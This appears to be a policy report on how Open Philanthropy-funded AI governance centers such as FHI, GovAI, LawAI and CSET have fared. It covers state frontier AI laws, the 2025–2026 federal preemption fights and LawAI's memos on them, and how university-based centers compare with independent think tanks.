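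In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, whose lab Open Philanthropy has funded, draws on the law and economics of human agents. When a client hires a broker, the broker knows more than the client, has some freedom in how to do the job, and may serve somebody else's interests. The client can offer a commission, check the broker's work, or sue. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well for AI agents. An AI agent doesn't need a commission, and it may act too quickly or in too complex a way for anyone to check. He wants agents to be visible to regulators and the people who deal with them, and he wants rules on liability. His approach keeps more of the responsibility on people and companies.

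Unclear laws are a problem for any agent that has to obey them. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to collect data from a public website whose terms forbid automated copying. Lawyers might disagree about whether this is a crime. An agent that refuses whenever there is doubt would be useless for much ordinary work, and one that accepts any plausible defense would restrain almost nobody. The agent could ask a person when in doubt, but that person may be the one who wants to break the law. Limiting the duty to obey to serious and well-understood crimes avoids many of these cases, but it leaves out much of the regulation that companies are most tempted to evade.

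Unjust laws are a harder problem. Human disobedience has sometimes protected people from their governments, as when citizens hid refugees from the police. An agent that refused to help them would make a cruel law more effective. Putting constitutional law above ordinary statutes helps only in countries with a decent constitution and courts that enforce it. A drafter could at least write the rule so that the agent must not break a law but need not help enforce it. The agent would then neither book the refugees' train tickets nor report them, which limits the harm but still leaves them without its help. The proposal is therefore safer for agents that work for governments than for personal assistants used by everyone.

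### The enacted laws

In 2025, California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a license or puts duties on AI systems themselves.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties reserved for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, don't punish whistleblowers |
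| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents |

SB 53 is the kind of hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered. A model's training compute triggers the law, but the largest developers must also explain how they govern themselves, secure their models' weights and manage risks from models they use only internally. Size is measured by revenue, including that of affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid these duties by splitting up a business. But a laboratory that spends $2 billion on research and has nothing to sell would avoid them, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test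 would cover it.

California's SB 53 also relies on broad principles, as Schuett and his co-authors recommended. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties against developers that break their promises. This gives companies room to improve their precautions, but it could also tempt them to promise less. Schuett and his co-authors wanted a regulator to supervise closely how companies interpret their duties, and SB 53 provides much less supervision than that.

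The EU AI Act gives regulators more discretion. Crossing 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable, and it can change the threshold without a new law. A distilled model that matched the best ones could therefore fall under the EU rules however little computing it took, but its developer couldn't be sure in advance whether it would.

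California's SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Such a register can help identify bad auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire good ones.

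### LawAI's comments in California

The expert group advising Newsom on AI published a draft of its report on 18 March 2025. On 8 April, Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of LawAI sent comments on definitions, stating that the views were their own.

They praised the group for recognizing in its draft that thresholds need updating, but wanted it to say plainly that a law would fail without updates. To reassure companies that feared surprises, they suggested a fixed review schedule and a clause limiting how far an agency could extend the law. They also wanted the group to recommend combining compute thresholds with capability tests, and to discuss exemptions for small businesses and open models.

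Arnold and Bernardo supported their case by claiming that the definition in the final SB 1047 could be updated only for inflation. This seems to be a mistake. The text that Bullock and his colleagues quote would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, although only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost limit.

The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared on 17 June. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues advise policymakers to have ways to adapt thresholds, including by replacing the metric if necessary. This is close to what Arnold and Bernardo wanted. The Governor of California (2025) confirmed that the final version incorporated public feedback, but did not credit this passage to anyone.

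LawAI's comments may have had some effect, but the group had already accepted the need for updates when it wrote the draft, and many other people advised it. The draft's reviewers included Anderljung of GovAI, Helen Toner of CSET, and professors from Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley. To trace LawAI's influence, one would have to compare the two versions and ask the writers why they made each change.

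The legislature was less receptive to the idea. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power before the final vote. Under the enacted law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

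## Advising on federal preemption of state AI laws

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI would matter much less if federal law overrode them. Since May 2025, members of Congress and President Trump have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Law reviews were too slow for this dispute because the Senate rewrote one proposal several times in June 2025 and voted on it on 1 July, before the August round of submissions. LawAI responded with short commentaries, some written within a day. No published grant record connects Open Philanthropy's money to any of these commentaries.

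### What Congress can do and a president can't

Congress can override state law by saying so in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, stops states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". A court can also find that a federal law overrides a state law by implication, for instance because a company can't obey both. An agency's rules can also override state law, but generally only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them.

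A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. He can tell the Justice Department to sue the state, but a judge has to agree that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. He can also tell agencies to withhold grants from the state, which leaves the law in force but makes it expensive to keep.

### The Byrd Rule and the House's ban

In May 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. To keep unrelated policies out of these bills, the Senate's Byrd Rule requires each provision to change federal spending or revenue in a way that isn't "merely incidental" to some other goal, or to be a necessary condition of a provision that does.

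In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, which LawAI republished from *Lawfare*, Weil (2025) argued that the ban failed this test. He compared it with a minimum wage increase that Democrats tried to pass in 2021. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, considered that increase's effects on the budget incidental, even though they would have been substantial. The AI ban had a much weaker connection to the budget. The House had attached it to $500 million for updating the Commerce Department's computer systems, and Weil thought nobody could seriously call a nationwide ban a necessary condition of those updates.

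Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee avoided the problem by making the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. On 21 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the new version, a decision Inside Global Tech called a surprise. Weil was probably right about the House's version, but his list of ways Republicans might still pass the ban, such as overruling the parliamentarian, did not include turning it into a funding condition.

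### The risk to broadband funds

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) had already promised states $42.45 billion for high-speed internet, and the Senate's version added $500 million. Cruz's committee said that only states that chose to take some of the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*.

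In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) asked how much such a state could lose. The bill let Commerce take back "grant funds", not just the new money, from a state that broke the condition. A state that accepted a small grant and later enforced an AI law, even by mistake, could therefore lose its entire broadband award. Across all states, the old money was 85 times the new. Commerce might also have been able to impose the AI condition on states that refused the new money, by taking back an old grant for poor performance and attaching the condition when it paid the money out again.

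The Senate changed the wording within days, apparently because the parliamentarian asked it to. In a follow-up that week, LawAI explained that states refusing the new money were now safe, but states accepting it could still lose all their funding. This is compatible with the statement from Cruz's committee, which addressed which states the ban would bind, not how much they could lose.

Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), two scholars at the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that the revision also meant rich states could ignore the ban. California's broadband award was $1.9 billion, about 0.6% of its annual budget. The ban would mostly have bound poorer rural states, although its supporters mainly wanted to stop California and New York.

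Bullock and Arnold also concluded that AI companies could probably enforce the ban themselves. The bill said that no state covered by the condition "may enforce" such laws, and courts had let private companies sue over similar wording in the airline act. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, drafted as a private memo on 26 June, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that letting companies sue would break the Byrd Rule. A state's promise to Commerce can be a condition of a grant, but a company's right to sue the state can't be, because the company isn't part of the agreement. They thought the threat to the old broadband money also broke the rule, and suggested how to fix both problems. The parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on either.

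### The Blackburn amendment

On 29 June Cruz agreed to a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It shortened the ban to five years and listed "generally applicable" laws that states could still enforce, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's rights to their name, voice and likeness. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers imitations of recording artists. But the exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

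Arnold and Bullock (2025) published their analysis of the amendment at 9:55 that evening. They asked whether the burden test applied to every law on the list or only to the last item, common law. The comma between the list and the test suggested that the test applied to every law. That reading also made more sense, since common law rarely singles out AI, whereas the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI. They concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and that companies would go to court over it in any case.

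The amendment added a new burden test, probably to narrow the existing exemption, but the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* presents the amendment as merely clarifying that exemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of more than 130 organizations read the amendment much as LawAI did, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

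On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, so no court had to interpret it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy.

### The executive order

Supporters of preemption tried and failed to add a similar ban to a defense bill that December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold.

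A draft of Trump's executive order on AI preemption leaked on 19 November, and Bullock (2025) wrote *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* within a day. He published a fuller version, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, after Trump signed the order.

The task force's main argument was likely to involve the "dormant commerce clause". The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even when Congress has not acted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that some state AI laws break this rule.

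Bullock replied that under *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), state laws are generally safe unless they deliberately favor local businesses. Supporters of the argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a law's burden on trade must not be "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Arizona law in that case required growers to pack their cantaloupes inside the state. The Court noted that it was not a safety law, and that the Court had long accepted local rules on safety. A judge could strike down New York's RAISE Act under *Pike* only by deciding that its safety benefits were small, and courts usually leave that decision to legislators. Bullock called the argument "legally meritless" in November and "legally dubious" in December.

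He was less sure about the order's threat to the BEAD funds that states weren't spending on building networks, an estimated $21 billion or more. In the closest precedent, which favored the states, a federal judge in Rhode Island had just ruled that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants.

In November Bullock suggested that states could challenge the withholding of broadband money as "arbitrary and capricious", a common ground for overturning an agency's decision. By December he had found that the broadband statute exempts these decisions from the law that sets that standard. The statute also requires states that sue under it to show corruption, fraud or misconduct. His November commentary had therefore made the states' position look somewhat stronger than it was, although he had warned that a reliable estimate would take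 more than a day. States could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Bullock concluded that nobody knew who would win, and that having to wait years for the money might deter some states anyway.

There is some evidence that the risk of losing federal funds discouraged state AI legislation. In April 2026, some Missouri lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because the state could lose $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The administration also applied pressure directly, telling the Utah Senate's Republican leader in February that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

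### The first court cases

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and health care. xAI used the commerce clause argument, among others. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later but relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department objected that the law made companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity.

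Colorado replaced the law in May, before the court ruled, so Bullock's prediction about the commerce clause remains untested. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but the governor had wanted to get rid of the law long before they were filed.

In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on using AI to make sexual images from pictures of real people, arguing that the ban violated free speech. The Justice Department supported xAI, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

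The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to argue that federal law against deceptive business practices overrides laws like Colorado's original one. Bullock expected states to win that dispute, because Colorado had banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and had not required any AI system to give false answers. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement along the lines the order had requested. It was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

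### One national market or fifty sets of rules

The main argument for preemption is that AI companies sell the same product everywhere. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says states' rules can conflict. For example, some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He also worries that small companies will withdraw from states where compliance costs too much (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

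The tech trade group CCIA counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025 and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. More than 90% of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

The main argument against preemption is that Congress might block state laws without replacing them. Weil found no precedent for such a broad ban without substantial federal policy, and noted that the airline act covered a much narrower subject. Even a temporary freeze could stop states from responding to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest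 state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

Bullock's proposal in *Lawfare*, as LawAI describes it, would have Congress gradually override narrow categories of state law, each time in exchange for substantive federal rules. This would address conflicting duties without leaving those categories unregulated, but states could no longer set stricter rules in them. The table compares what four federal proposals would exchange.

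| Proposal | What states would give up | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Enforcing most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft), June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
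| Planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, with more incident reporting and new duties concerning AI that helps build AI |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. The act is closer to Bullock's trade than the earlier proposals are, because it limits preemption to three subjects. It also preserves "generally applicable" state laws, but LawAI warned in a later commentary that nobody knows how courts would interpret that phrase for AI.

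Trahan's revision would preempt less state law than the July version. If the federal law required incident reports within seven days and a state then required them within three, the July version would block the state's deadline, while the revision would let it stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Trahan may go ahead without him. As of early December, Congress had passed no statute preempting state AI laws.

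### How much the memos mattered

LawAI says it became the "go-to advisor" on the moratorium in June 2025, that it briefed congressional staff, and that its memos circulated widely. It doesn't name the offices it briefed or any senator who changed a vote.

Five days before the Senate vote, Cochrane and Fitzhenry quoted LawAI's first broadband memo in an article for a conservative audience. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cited Bullock's analysis of the commerce clause. LawAI lists CNN, the Financial Times and Politico among the outlets that interviewed its staff about the executive order.

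But others besides LawAI gave this advice. On 27 June 2025, the former chief counsel of the agency that runs BEAD warned about the broadband condition in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner 2025). Lawyers at the firm Jones Walker published *When Federal Preemption Meets AI Regulation* (Loring, Lee and Ryan 2025) on 20 November, as quickly as Bullock finished his analysis. The ban would probably have failed even without LawAI, because 99 senators voted to remove it and state legislators, unions and children's groups all campaigned against it.

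The memos could have affected the wording of the bill more easily than the vote. Soon after Bullock and Arnold warned that the ban might reach states that refused the new broadband money, the Senate revised the bill so that it wouldn't. The timing suggests the memo may have had some influence, but LawAI attributes the change to the parliamentarian, and nobody has said publicly whether she or her staff had read the memo.

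## Judging university centers against think tanks

Nobody has identified a clause or vote that LawAI's memos changed, and the same is true of most research on AI policy. Whether a center still exists is easier to observe, but it is an incomplete measure because an organization, its team, its research and its funding can each outlast the others. A funder should therefore know which of them it wants to preserve.

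### What it means for a center to survive

Oxford set up FHI for three years, and it lasted 18. Sandberg is sad to see it go but doesn't think every institute should last forever. He warns that organizations can lose their purpose and keep using resources that would do more good elsewhere. He has a point, though he may also find the thought consoling because his own institute has just closed. UCLA's law fellowships had a three-year plan, so ending on time doesn't mean they failed.

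FHI and GovAI show how much depends on what a funder counts.

| | FHI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Closed in 2024 | Had its first full year as an independent organization in 2025 |
| Team | Scattered, with some members now at GovAI and the Oxford Martin School | Only one of the nine people pictured at the 2017 launch is still in the leadership |
| Line of research | Continues at GovAI, Cambridge and elsewhere | Goes back to a Yale group founded in 2016 |
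| Funding | Much of its largest grant went unspent | Open Philanthropy and other donors kept giving |

GovAI's line of research is ten years old, but GovAI has been a separate legal entity for only about two years. FHI looks like a failure in the first and last rows of the table and a success in the third.

Counting the people who stayed can be especially misleading. Sandberg's memoir includes a photograph of nine people at the Oxford program's launch, and only one of them, Garfinkel, is now on GovAI's leadership team or board. Another, Jade Leung, has become the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute, according to GovAI. A funder that counted only continuing staff would record her departure as a loss, even though putting people like her in government was one of the program's aims.

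### The record so far

The last four rows of this table are there for comparison. Where a center's founding date is missing, the table gives the year of its first known grant, and a dash marks other missing information. The table leaves out the Vista Institute, which mainly recruits scholars to the field.

| Center | Start | Host | End, or latest sign of activity | Reliance on one funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
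| FHI | 2005 | Oxford's philosophy faculty | Closed April 2024, after freezes on hiring and fundraising | 60% from the Oxford Martin School until 2016, then mainly Open Philanthropy |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | Oxford | Closed July 2025, no public reason | At least $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, share unknown |
| UCLA law fellowships | 2017 | UCLA School of Law | Planned term ended around 2020 | One known grant |
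| Thompson's lab | 2020 (grant) | MIT | Has a grant running to 2027 | $20.3 million from Open Philanthropy, share unknown |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 2025 (grant) | Oxford Martin School | Has a grant running to 2029 | $5.4 million from Open Philanthropy, share unknown |
| Kolt's lab | 2025 (grant) | Hebrew University | Received its grant in June 2025 | $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy, share unknown |
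| GovAI | 2016 | Yale, then Oxford, a sponsor and itself | Hiring in 2026 | Roughly 43% to 60% of spending in 2024 and 2025 |
| LawAI | 2020 | Itself | Published its annual report in 2026 | Less than 3% in known grants through 2024, but possibly almost half |
| CSET | 2019 | Georgetown | Hiring in September 2026 | $55 million founding grant, but no Open Philanthropy gift listed for 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge | — | — |
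| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | — | RAND | Published its liability primer in 2024 | $6 million from Open Philanthropy, share unknown |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2024 (grant) | — | Has a grant running to 2027 | $11.5 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, share unknown |

This is a small sample, and funders chose most of it. Open Philanthropy looked for people it considered promising, and its choice of person often determined the university, as with Dafoe at Yale and Oxford. Both centers that closed were in the same Oxford faculty, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about universities than two. The independent groups are young and have mostly operated while interest in AI was rising, and none has had to survive a long period of declining donor interest.

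LawAI came closest to running out of money at the end of 2023, when it had about ten weeks of spending left. FHI had money but could not use it to hire staff. These cases suggest that a university center should worry most about its administrators and an independent center about its donors, though two cases can't establish a rule.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would be a good test of whether FHI's trouble came from its subject. Sandberg describes it as in many ways a sibling of FHI, with the same core focus but different approaches. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped start it in 2012 while he was FHI's administrator and became its founding executive director. He now directs a program on AI at another Cambridge center, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and is a research professor at the university. At least one person from FHI has therefore been able to keep doing this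 kind of work at a university. A funder who wanted to learn more from Cambridge would need to ask how long its appointments took and who approved them.

### CSET and the Georgetown model

CSET is the strongest evidence against blaming universities in general for FHI's hiring problems. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch it. That is more than Open Philanthropy's known grants to FHI, Thompson's lab and GovAI combined. It is also $11 million a year, about twice the yearly amount promised to FHI in the 2018 award, which FHI couldn't fully spend.

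Open Philanthropy later added $8 million in general support. CSET eventually announced more than $100 million in funding through 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *New Grant Agreement Boosts CSET Funding to More than $100 Million*. CSET clearly managed to hire, though the claim that it quickly became the world's largest AI policy research organization is its own.

One likely reason Georgetown could absorb so much more than Oxford is that CSET belongs to the Walsh School of Foreign Service, where writing reports for officials is normal, while FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty. Georgetown also took on CSET as a new organization with its money already promised, whereas FHI asked an existing office to handle several times its usual workload. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, so he knew how to manage a large organization.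 These explanations are guesses, because nobody has published a comparison of the two universities' hiring procedures.

In 2025, CSET, a large center with specialized staff, examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to see which companies were supplying the Chinese military. The study needed people who could read Chinese, handle data and understand military purchasing. According to CSET, the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive story on it, and the chairman of the House committee on China spoke at a related conference. A law professor with two fellows would have struggled to do this study in a year, whether at a university or a think tank.

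CSET may also become the best test of whether a center can continue after its founding funder's support ends. It names 13 donors who made gifts in 2025, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. The gifts, which CSET reports in ranges, total at least about $2.4 million, though the two largest could be far above their $1 million minimum. Older grants may have paid for much of that year, so the list doesn't show that CSET has replaced its original funding. In September 2026, CSET was still advertising a senior research position, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*.

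The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank that studies AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 for it over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The grant is more than twice the total of the funder's known grants for legal research, and its annual value exceeds LawAI's total spending in 2025. So by 2025 Open Philanthropy was willing to give a think tank general support on the scale it once gave FHI, though this is better evidence of the funder's confidence than of the think tank's results.

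### How the settings compare

The table gives a documented case for each setting and says how much the cases prove.

| | University | Independent group | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring speed | Oxford froze FHI's hiring, but Georgetown let CSET grow quickly | GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025 | The particular host matters more than the type |
| Overhead | Coefficient Giving pays at most 10% of direct costs | GovAI spent about 20% of its 2025 budget on facilities and equipment | Universities look cheaper to the funder, partly because they bear some costs |
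| Freedom of topic | FHI studied uploading minds to computers | GovAI compared data center costs in two countries | Which setting is freer is a matter of opinion |
| Peer review | FHI produced 40 journal papers in under two years | Eleven outsiders reviewed GovAI's estimate of bioterrorism risk | Both can get outside scrutiny |
| Training | FHI funded doctoral students | GovAI hosted 81 three-month fellows in 2025 | Universities offer depth, and GovAI reaches more people |
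| Credibility with officials | CSET staff testified to Congress twice in 2025 | LawAI briefed congressional staff | The value of a university's name is a matter of opinion |
| Job security | FHI extended about 30% of its contracts | GovAI's research scholars get one year | A university job is not necessarily a secure one |
| Timeliness | CSET researchers argued publicly against a ban on state AI laws before Congress had decided | LawAI published on the same ban within hours of an amendment | Both can be fast |

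A funder that looks only at its own budget will underestimate what a university center costs. If GovAI's $11.9 million of spending in 2025 had gone through a university under the 10% cap, the university could have charged at most $1.1 million for overhead. GovAI spent more than twice that on facilities and equipment alone, though some of this was the one-time cost of its London office. The university would have had to cover the difference with other funds.

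Freedom to choose a topic seems to depend more on funding than on the type of institution. FHI had a university's protection, but Sandberg quotes someone there complaining that a shortage of unrestricted funds forced it to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. Private donors might then see that work and decide not to give. Open Philanthropy ended that cycle by paying for research that few other funders would have supported, and the university housed it for years.

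Independent groups have to please different people than university centers do. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice from governments and AI companies, and it chooses many of its subjects with those readers in mind. This makes its work more useful to them, but it may have to postpone questions that no official is asking yet. A group can reserve money for such questions, as LawAI does with its Legal Frontiers team.

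Think tanks can have their work peer reviewed too. GovAI publishes in academic journals, and for its bioterrorism estimate it recruited six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Their median estimates were similar to the author's, but all the estimates were very uncertain. This was probably a better check on a forecast than review by two anonymous professors. The weakness is that GovAI chose when to seek such a review, while journals require one for every paper.

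The effect of a university's name on officials is especially hard to isolate. Christoph Winter spoke to the European Parliament as both the head of LawAI and a Cambridge professor. CSET has Georgetown's name, but its staff also include former officials, and a former under secretary of commerce sits on the advisory board it launched in October 2025. The 2018 poll on trust in university researchers is little help because its respondents were members of the public, not officials.

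Most claims about officials' use of research come from the researchers themselves. CSET reports that its work in 2025 directly informed the Pentagon's policies and the final recommendations of a national commission on biotechnology. That may well be true, but CSET doesn't identify a policy or recommendation that changed. GovAI's secondments are easier to verify, because it placed people in Britain's technology department and at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body that advises governments. These placements show that GovAI's people had access, but they don't show what those people changed.

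A funder could learn more by picking ten recent decisions on AI and asking the officials who worked on each one what they had read and whom they had called. The interviewer should not name the funder's grantees first, since a polite official will usually agree that a familiar report was helpful. It would also be useful to know if officials mentioned a consulting firm and a trade association every time but never a center.

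### One funder behind many voices

The main objection to concentrated funding is that one foundation can decide what a young field studies and who gets to study it. If it funds people who already share its priorities, and those people hire others like themselves, the field will lean toward those priorities even if the foundation never tells anyone what to write.

Open Philanthropy's worry about academics relabeling their existing work is some evidence for this, because it implies that the foundation wanted researchers to take up questions they would not otherwise have chosen. That was a reasonable aim for a foundation with a particular concern, but it is also what critics mean by shaping a field.

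Several people have worked for more than one of these organizations. Helen Toner investigated Open Philanthropy's grant to UCLA, helped found CSET and now leads it as interim executive director, and sits on GovAI's board. Matheny went from leading CSET to running RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. In 2025 Robert Trager co-directed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and led GovAI's work on international governance, according to the UN telecommunications agency ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). He is also on LawAI's board. GovAI says its alumni have gone to work at CSET and RAND, and some of its 2025 fellows have joined LawAI.

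In a field this small, the same people would probably meet often whoever paid them. But if GovAI, LawAI and the Oxford Martin initiative agree, a senator's aide should not treat that as three independent opinions.

Open Philanthropy's best reply is that few others shared its interest in transformative AI or would pay for work on it. Karnofsky had also been open from the start to analysis that argued against regulation. FHI could also reply that academic funders had shaped its questions long before Open Philanthropy did. Sandberg says unrestricted money left the institute free to expand as it thought best.

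These replies answer the charge that the funder dictated results, but they don't fully answer the charge that it selected people likely to reach the conclusions it wanted. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy as "aligned with FHI's mission", so an FHI researcher could follow his own judgment and still reach the conclusions the funder hoped for. Karnofsky's openness to arguments against regulation would be more convincing if the funder had then supported several groups that made them.

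Researchers at these groups disagree mostly about how to govern advanced AI, including how much to rely on liability and on existing agencies. Few of them would agree that the whole subject is a distraction from problems such as biased hiring software.

Tenure can protect a professor such as Parson at UCLA, but not the fellows whose pay depends on a grant. Most people in these centers never had tenure. A tenured professor still needs money for assistants and workshops, so offending a funder may leave the professor with a job but no research group.

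Disclosing donors helps readers more than it helps researchers. CSET names its donors and gives a range for each gift. GovAI names its main donors, which for 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, but doesn't give amounts. LawAI says that donations help it stay independent of commercial and political influence, but outsiders cannot check this without the donors' names.

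CSET's list also shows that replacing one foundation with many donors can create new conflicts. Google's charitable arm gave at least $1 million in 2025, Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. CSET studies AI companies and writes about the export controls that limit Nvidia's sales to China. Nvidia's gift is unlikely to sway a center of CSET's size, and CSET says it accepts money only from those who respect its independence. Readers can take the gifts into account only because CSET published them. GovAI currently refuses money from companies, which avoids this problem but leaves it more dependent on a few philanthropists.

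A funder that wants independent advice could give longer grants, so that a center isn't always about to ask for more money. It could also encourage other donors to contribute before it increases its own share, and pay someone who doubts its assumptions to review the center's work. These steps wouldn't make a center fully independent, but each would make it easier for the center to disagree with the funder.

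### A checklist for a proposed center

1. **Who can approve a job offer, and how many can they handle in a year?** Open Philanthropy tied part of its 2018 award to hiring at FHI, but Oxford controlled the appointments.
2. **Does the host value what the center will produce?** A school of foreign service has reason to value CSET's reports. A philosophy faculty had little use for much of FHI's work.
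3. **How long could the center last without its largest donor?** LawAI nearly ran out of money in 2023. FHI had reserves, though reserves can't lift a hiring freeze.
4. **Who takes over if the director leaves?** Garfinkel was ready to lead GovAI when Dafoe went to DeepMind. Kolt's lab may find it harder to replace its founder.
5. **Could the center move?** GovAI left Oxford with a sponsor to receive its money, and most of its members already worked elsewhere. FHI considered leaving when it was already in serious trouble.
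6. **Who on the board could afford to annoy the main funder?** Two of GovAI's five directors work at other centers that Open Philanthropy has funded.
7. **Can readers see who pays, and roughly how much?** They can at CSET, but not at LawAI.
8. **Who checks the work before it comes out?** GovAI asked specialists and forecasters to review its bioterrorism estimate.
9. **How soon will people need the answer?** LawAI wrote memos for Congress in a day and sent its article on law-following AI to a law review. A center that can do only one of these should choose its subjects accordingly.
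10. **What would count as failure, and who will check?** Open Philanthropy listed good questions to ask about FHI in 2017 but never published answers in its write-up of the next award.
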